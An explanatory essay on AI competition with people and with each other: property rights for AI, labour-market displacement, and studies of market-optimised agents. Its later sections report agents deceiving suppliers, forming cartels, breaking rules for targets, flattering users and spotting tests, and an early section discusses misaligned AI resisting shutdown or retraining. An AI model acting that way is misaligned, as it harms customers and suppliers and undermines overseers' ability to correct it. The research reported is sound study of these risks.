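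*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, explains why strong agents might protect weak ones even without feeling sympathy for them. Under a rule of law, most agents commit to helping the victim whenever one group attacks another. Anyone who wants to rob people must therefore secretly recruit allies who together hold more than half of all power, and any of them might report the plan. The allies also have to worry about becoming the next victims.

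Suppose people own 2% of the world's wealth and many AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems took people's property and divided it in proportion to what each already owned, each would become about 2% richer. An AI that expected the theft to raise its chance of losing everything by more than 2 percentage points would do better to oppose it.

The post describes two situations in which this protection fails. First, an AI more powerful than everyone else combined needs no allies. Second, if there is a clear line between people and machines, each AI can expect the others to side against people without believing that it will be next. In one of many historical examples, European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking most of the land that Native Americans lived on. The post therefore recommends a single legal system for everyone and expresses hope for many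 kinds of robots and human-machine hybrids, which would leave no obvious place to draw the line.

Some writers would go further and let AI systems own property. *The case for AI property rights* argues that an AI without rights has little to lose from a revolt, while one with savings and trading partners would risk losing both. Even an AI whose only goal was to get paperclips could earn money and buy them instead of revolting.

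Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar case with game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under present law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. A misaligned AI that is capable enough will expect this and resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help either, since people might withdraw that right once they could build something better.

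Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI could then make many small trades, such as computing time for a medical discovery, and each side would lose the future trades if it attacked. War would also destroy resources. If it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

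The same calculation is less reassuring if the AI is very likely to win. If it had a 99% chance of winning and war destroyed only 1% of resources, fighting would be worth about 98% of all resources to the AI. It would accept a peace that left people with up to 2%, but it would rather fight than respect their legal title to half the world. People could then have peace only by losing most of their property.

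Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it could defeat humans with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with them. Even with the rights they propose, humans and AIs might attack each other if each expected the other to attack. They still think these rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

Property rights for AI would weaken the protection people get from owning capital, because AI systems that kept their earnings would no longer pass them to human shareholders. Critch and Tsimerman's story of mass starvation begins with a similar change in the law. The case for AI property rights is therefore strongest if developers fail to align AI, since the owners of aligned AI would not need to offer it property in exchange for cooperation.

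Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets from people, so that the balance of power does not shift too quickly. But companies already copy and improve their AI systems, and competition gives them a reason to continue.

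## How people fare when AI competes with them for customers and jobs

Few people own enough capital to live on, so most still need someone to pay for their work. Some economists expect customers to keep paying for human work because people have better taste than AI, or because customers like things made by people. A 2026 experiment tested both ideas in a small market with real money.

### Whether people design better games than AI

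*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three online studies with 1,025 Americans. In the first, 296 people each designed three computer games with an AI coding agent. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one that resembled Tetris, and sent the agent three messages asking for improvements, testing the game between messages. The same people then each stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a stranger's improved game instead of the basic one, and the stranger received that amount as a bonus.

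A language model working alone designed the competing games. It received the basic game and a standard request to make it more creative and fun, then sent one message to the same coding agent and couldn't test or revise the result. Because AI wrote the code for every game, the contest tested who had the better ideas.

Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's. In the second study, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, designed games in the same way. The third study offered a mix of all these games to 549 new buyers. The professionals' games also drew lower offers than the AI's, but relative to how much prices varied, the gap was about half the amateurs' gap in the first study. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. The AI was ahead at almost every level of the price range, so even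 the best human designers did not beat its best games.

The AI's message averaged 235 words, while a professional's three messages totaled 89 words. The AI may have won partly by supplying more ideas. But the professionals also had little room to use their skill in so few words, and a studio would normally spend months testing a game with players.

To test whether buyers prefer human work for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them who had designed each game. Buyers who didn't know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew paid 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference has a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so buyers may have had a preference for human design worth a few cents, but any such preference was too weak to offset the AI's advantage. Also telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

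Conlon and Schwardmann list several limits. The sums were small, people designed each game in minutes, and buyers played for about a minute. They expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music, books or scientific research. Buyers might also care more about a designer they knew. We can learn even less from the experiment about nurses, waiters or musicians on stage, because the person is part of what their customers are buying.

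The designers didn't expect this. Before reading the AI's idea, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people who expected AI to replace them would give up on skills too early. These designers instead underestimated the AI, and people who don't expect to lose their work have little reason to retrain.

The designers also enjoyed the work. On average, they would have paid 32 cents for a link to their own game, three times what a buyer gained from the AI's better design. With one buyer per game, as in the first study, replacing the designer could destroy more value than it created. But a commercial game has thousands of buyers, so their combined gain would usually exceed the designer's loss. GDP would include spending on the games and the designer's pay, but not the designer's pleasure in the work.

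### A job market with only AI agents

Competition can also push down the price of work when every worker is an AI agent. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance platform called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains. Training costs it a round's income but improves its skill, and better work raises its public rating. The platform ranks bidders by a score, with some random variation:

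score = rating^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ bid)^0.4

A weaker agent can always compete by working for less. For example, an agent rated 0.6 that bids 65% of the budget ties with an agent rated 0.8 that bids the full budget.

How far prices fell depended on the platform's rules. When the platform published the last round's winning prices, agents undercut each other and trained less. Winning bids ended up at 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. When clients paid according to quality instead of paying a flat fee, the model's measure of client benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

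A few agents could dominate because an AI agent, unlike a person, can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality between agents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all get an equal share and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything. In a test with agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 when the platform offered one type of job. With 64 types, each with its own rating, agents could specialise and the coefficient fell to 0.24.

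The leading models dominated less when eight language models competed against two simple programs and each could do only three jobs per round. The top two each took about 15% of the market, compared with 10% in an equal split. The leader, GPT-OSS-120B, bid aggressively, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget, and won 93% of the time. In another test, agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts.

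Chiu and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as forecasts. The main experiments draw the quality of each job from an agent's skill score instead of having the agent do the work. The model also leaves out disputes with clients and the cost of computing, so it can't show where real prices would stop falling. No people work on the platform, so no one suffers hardship when an agent earns less. But where people and AI compete for the same job, a lower price for AI also lowers what a person can charge.

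### How much freelance work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often people and AI might compete for the same job. Its 240 projects come from professionals who had already completed them, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

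| AI system | Results published | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (the Chinese news report gave 16.1%), and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

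A score of 41% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41% of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require physical work or conversations with a client, and some that are hard to judge, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the remaining tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. An illustrator, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and revise work they don't like.

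The score helps show when trying AI first would save a client money. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and, if it fails, pays a person the average $633. At a success rate of 15.8%, this costs $683 on average, which is more than hiring the person directly. At 41.3%, it costs $522. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 24%, which the best model passed between July and November.

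At the higher rate, freelancers lose an average of $261 per project. The client keeps $111 of that, and $150 goes to the AI company and its suppliers. These figures assume that the newer model costs the same to run, that it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and that checking its work is free. If checking takes $111 worth of the client's time, the client saves nothing.

### What has happened to freelancers and call-centre workers

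The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online freelance platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out. Another study found that demand for writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to AI. Qualifications, experience and client ratings became weaker predictors of who would get hired, while the hourly rate became a stronger one. A translator with ten years of good reviews may therefore find it harder to charge more than a beginner does.

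Some clients are spending more on other work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from this finding. Also, a translator who loses work can't necessarily take an AI project instead.

Call centres are a larger test because they employ millions of people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have affected both, which suggests a cause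 specific to call centres.

Yet call centres in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan explains in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that this doesn't rule out displacement, because the industry might have grown faster without AI. AI can also bring work to poorer countries. It makes customer support staff more productive, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that it makes labour easier to trade across languages. Some jobs lost in rich countries may have moved abroad instead of disappearing. Proposed US laws against offshoring could slow Philippine hiring for reasons unrelated to automation.

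Revelio Labs also found that only 10.8% of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. This is some of the most direct evidence of harm, but people also left call centres for worse jobs before AI, and these figures don't show whether their moves have become worse.

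### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on ordinary employees comes from the payroll records of millions of Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

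The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If their employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would put employment in exposed jobs only 11% below where it started. Most of the gap comes from weaker hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it without claiming to prove that AI caused it.

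Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and took them from near zero to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Technology companies had also hired heavily while borrowing was cheap. The rate increases and the earlier hiring would both have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

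Remote work could also reduce the hiring of beginners, because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, where beginners may be harder to train. The review *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that in some settings the apparent effect of AI is considerably weaker once researchers account for remote work. Other studies in the review find no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. National studies from Denmark and the United States, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no clear link between AI and total employment.

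The age pattern could come from either AI or expensive credit, because a company that wants fewer staff often stops hiring before it fires anyone, which hurts young people most. The timing is more informative, because the gap was still widening in mid-2026, even though the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and the hiring boom had ended well before that. Interest rates and over-hiring may therefore explain much of the early decline, but they are less convincing explanations for what has happened since.

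Newer evidence also links AI agents to slower growth in job adverts. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines nearly 35 million US job adverts with data on AI use. It counts a firm as exposed to agents if its share price tends to move with the amount of work that AI agents do each week. After an upgrade to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another had 4.7% lower growth in job adverts over six months. The gap was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Once the study accounted for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference.

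Interest rates can't easily explain a change that follows a software release. But share prices also reflect fears that AI will take a firm's customers. If clients can now build the software a company sells them, the company may stop hiring without automating any jobs. The people it would have hired still lose out to AI, but through competition for customers.

### Pay and the labour share

If AI were replacing workers throughout the economy, labour's share of national income should eventually fall. But this measure is a poor early warning. The US labour share dropped by several percentage points between 2000 and the mid-2010s, before generative AI existed, so another drop wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

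The effects that researchers have found so far would also be hard to see in labour's share of national income. Suppose young workers in jobs exposed to AI earn 2% of all pay, and their total pay falls by 19% while national income stays the same. A labour share of 60% would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, and by less if those workers found other jobs.

Total pay can rise where AI is spreading. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found average gains in pay and employment in sectors more exposed to AI, but losses where AI directly replaces what workers do. Labour's share of income could still fall in a sector with rising pay if profits grew faster.

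### How much of this is harm

The case that AI displaces workers is strongest for freelance writing and translation, fairly strong for call centres, and plausible but disputed for young employees. None of the studies finds displacement across a whole economy. But most of the data end before Fable 5.2 came out, and firms take time to reorganise around a new model, so today's employment figures are weak evidence of how the newest models will affect jobs.

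Displacement figures are also a poor guide to who suffers most. Suppose clients pay $200 for a certain kind of project until AI can do it for $50. One freelancer could earn $120 elsewhere in the same hours, so she switches and is $80 worse off. Another could earn only $20 elsewhere, so he keeps the work by charging just under $50 and is about $150 worse off. Employment statistics might count the first freelancer as displaced and the second as unaffected. The growing importance of price on Upwork is therefore at least as worrying as the 7% fall in demand.

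Clients save about $150 in both cases. Society gains $70 in the first case, and the gain and loss cancel out in the second. If clients are themselves businesses in competitive markets, much of the saving should reach consumers as lower prices. Researchers have measured workers' losses far more often than these savings, so the evidence can't show whether people as a whole are better or worse off.

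The evidence on junior jobs reveals little about how much of the harm comes from competition, since even a monopolist would have reasons to automate. Competition makes firms more likely to pass the savings from automation on to customers, but it also gives them a reason to let go of junior staff they would rather keep. Payroll records can be used to count the jobs that young people didn't get, but they don't show whether those people found something better, took worse work or are still looking.

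## How AI agents behave when they are optimised to win in markets

In Chiu and colleagues' simulated job market, agents won work by bidding less or improving their skills. Real sellers can also lie about what they offer. If lying sells more, a company that tunes an AI agent for sales may unintentionally teach it to lie. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this happens.

### Training models to please an audience

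El and Zou set up three contests, in which language models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, each with its own biography.

For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Every character commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. Each contest used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

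Training helped a little. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained Llama's in 55.9% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Its campaign statements won 54.9%, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%. Real people also slightly preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78.

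The table shows how often GPT-4o found each problem before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns give the relative changes, averaged across both models and both training methods.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average change | Average change with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
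| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

### What the percentages mean

The paper reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% is relative to a small starting rate. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a serious increase, but GPT-4o found no disinformation in the other 95%. The 7.5% means that Qwen's posts beat an even split by 7.5 percentage points, not that people engaged 7.5% more.

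Those two figures come from the same model. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the rises in disinformation and populism reported beside it come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points.

The evidence on deceptive marketing is especially weak. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the whole increase comes from one run. In the other two, the check flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

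Deception and success didn't always increase together. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training with text feedback, but its pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 29%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences, so these increases are the paper's most reliable findings.

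The experiment also leaves out what happens after a sale, such as a customer finding that the watch case isn't silicone and asking for a refund. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims. They also point out that this omission matters less if AI agents do the shopping, because a simulated customer is then a fairly accurate copy of the real one.

Competition plays a smaller part than the paper's title suggests. During training, each model's drafts compete only with each other, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way. Competition between firms gives them a stronger reason to do this, but El and Zou didn't vary how much of it there was. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts would also help, because any further training can change how often a model makes things up.

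GPT-4o's judgments add some uncertainty to the rates in the table. El and Zou compared them with human judgments on 20 examples of each problem. GPT-4o's judgments matched the human ones on 18 of the 20 examples for four of the problems and on 16 for encouraging harmful behaviour. Samples this small can't rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, which is as high as some of the rates in the table.

### Competing vending machines

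Frontier models sometimes cheat when instructed to make money, even without extra training. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, created a test called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go bankrupt. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts.

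In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but each gets its own score. The agents get into price wars, and some try to end them by fixing prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five such games between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

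In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

Newer models have not always behaved better. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less and showed none of the deception seen in earlier versions, but Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3,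 Opus 5 didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but that all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

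In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to sell at $1.00. Opus 5.5 told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Opus 5.5 had no rivals in that run, so competitive pressure can't explain the lie. The instruction to maximise its balance may have been enough to cause it.

These kinds of misconduct harm different people. A false quote takes money from a supplier, and some of it may reach customers as lower prices. A cartel makes customers pay more, and it reflects too little competition rather than too much.

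Agents can also keep prices high without making an agreement. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents couldn't talk to each other and had no instructions to collude, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. This kind of collusion is harder to address under competition law, which mostly targets agreements.

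### Whether cheating paid

If dishonest agents consistently earned more, market selection would tend to spread them, as Hendrycks fears. The vending machine results don't show that dishonesty earns more, because the balances below come from runs without rivals, while the cartels formed in Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
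| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

The most honest model earned the most, and Fable 5, the model most inclined to form cartels, came last in its Arena games. But Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both colluded less and earned less than the models before them, and GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games while cheating its suppliers. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the table can't be used to measure how much any of them gained by lying. To measure that, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without a reliable ban on lying.

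Price could also favour a less honest agent. Running the more honest GPT-6 Astra for the simulated year costs $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead falls from about $1,100 to about $400, which is well within the normal variation between runs. An owner who looked only at profit would therefore have little reason to choose Astra.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that a simulation doesn't prove how Opus 5 would behave in a live business. One reason is that models can detect that they are in a test, as when Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, but Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell tests from real work.

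An agent that suspects it is being tested can also do worse at business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from a paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its low score is weak evidence of how well it would run a real shop.

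### Breaking rules to reach a target

Other tests give an agent a target and a rule that makes the target harder to reach. In December 2025 Miles Li and colleagues published a benchmark with 40 scenarios, each tying the agent's performance to a measurable target. Some versions order the agent to reach the target by any means, while others only put pressure on it. Comparing the two helps to distinguish obedience from the agent's own choice to cheat. Nine of the 12 models they tested broke the rules in 30% to 50% of cases.

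OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement on a related test. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

But a model that behaves well in one test may behave badly in another. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers in the vending machine test, which Andon Labs had never seen an earlier GPT model do.

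### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that it had tuned partly to please users. The new version praised poor ideas and agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

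OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily if they had the flattering version. Staff responsible for the model's tone had found it too eager to please, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT wrote in an internal message in October that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

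The message shows that competition gave OpenAI a reason to care about what keeps users coming back. But it was written six months after the update, so it can't show that rivals caused the April decision. A company without rivals might also have wanted people to use its product more.

### Whether careful firms and customers can prevent this

One could reply that these are ordinary mistakes in training or measurement that a careful firm can fix. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to test for flattery before future releases. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels also suggests that a developer can remove a specific bad behaviour, although Andon Labs doesn't explain what changed.

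But a firm will fix a problem only if it notices the problem and has a reason to act. Users spotted the flattery because it was absurd. A slightly flattering model might have passed the same trial, raised daily use and stayed in place. The trial results also gave OpenAI a reason not to act.

The company that tunes a model may not be the one that built it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their election data. They found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media engagement, so a shop could take a carefully aligned model and tune it for sales. Models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen and Llama, can be tuned without such a service.

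Customers may themselves limit deception by leaving sellers who deceive them. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose between AI assistants and changed their preferences based only on whether the answers were correct. The most accurate assistant, Qwen3, ended up with 57.8% of the questions, twice the 28.9% it would have received if they had been divided in proportion to accuracy. Honest and accurate sellers could do very well in such a market, although Qwen3 got only 36% when it entered halfway through.

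These users found out at once whether each answer was right, but real customers often don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest seller wins 44 of 100 shoppers and a lying one wins 56. Each customer brings $10 in profit on the first purchase and another $40 on later ones, unless they discover a lie and leave after the first. The honest seller earns $2,200. The liar earns $2,800 if nobody finds out and $560 if everybody does. The liar earns more than the honest seller as long as fewer than about 27% of its customers discover the lie.

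If shoppers buy only once, the liar earns $560 and the honest seller $440, no matter how many shoppers discover the lie afterwards. Customers can therefore protect themselves best when they buy often and can easily check what they got, such as when they buy lunch from a vending machine. They are less able to protect themselves when they buy a house, or medical advice that they can't judge. Refunds, public reviews and fines can help by making sellers lose money when a lie is discovered, even if the customer never returns.

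Agents that run real businesses could provide better evidence than these simulations. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into discounts. By that August, AI agents were managing seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The project has since grown into shops and cafes, where agents have to deal with customers who can come back and complain, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

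## What economic models say about rivalry and safety

The companies that build AI agents compete too, and they can get ahead by spending less time on safety. In the earlier example, two firms could only keep a safeguard or drop it, but economists have also built models in which developers choose how much safety to give up. In most of these models, rivalry makes a disaster more likely, but in a few it makes one less likely.

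### A race between teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

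A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, so all n teams choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ on average. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

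s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this value is 1 or more, teams take every precaution. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team expects to win less often. It rises with µ, because capability then decides most races and cutting corners gains little.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams, e = 1 | Risk with five teams, e = 1 | Risk with five teams, e = 0.5 |
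|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level according to the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 sets its safety level at 0.1, so a close race nearly always ends in disaster.

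Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. When µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. They can neither agree to slow down nor punish a team that cheats, so the model leaves out most of the ways real rivals might restrain themselves.

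### Why firms might race towards an outcome they expect to be bad

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If an industry's total resources stay the same while the number of firms grows, a larger share of those resources goes to speed. A single firm gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also gains a better chance of beating them to it. As a result, AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

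When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it builds AGI than if nobody does. In an example with invented figures, safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. Whichever firm wins, there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. On average, the winner gains $40 billion from safe AGI and loses $60 billion from catastrophe, for a net loss of $20 billion. But a firm that lets a rival win loses $60 billion on average. Every firm therefore tries to win, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

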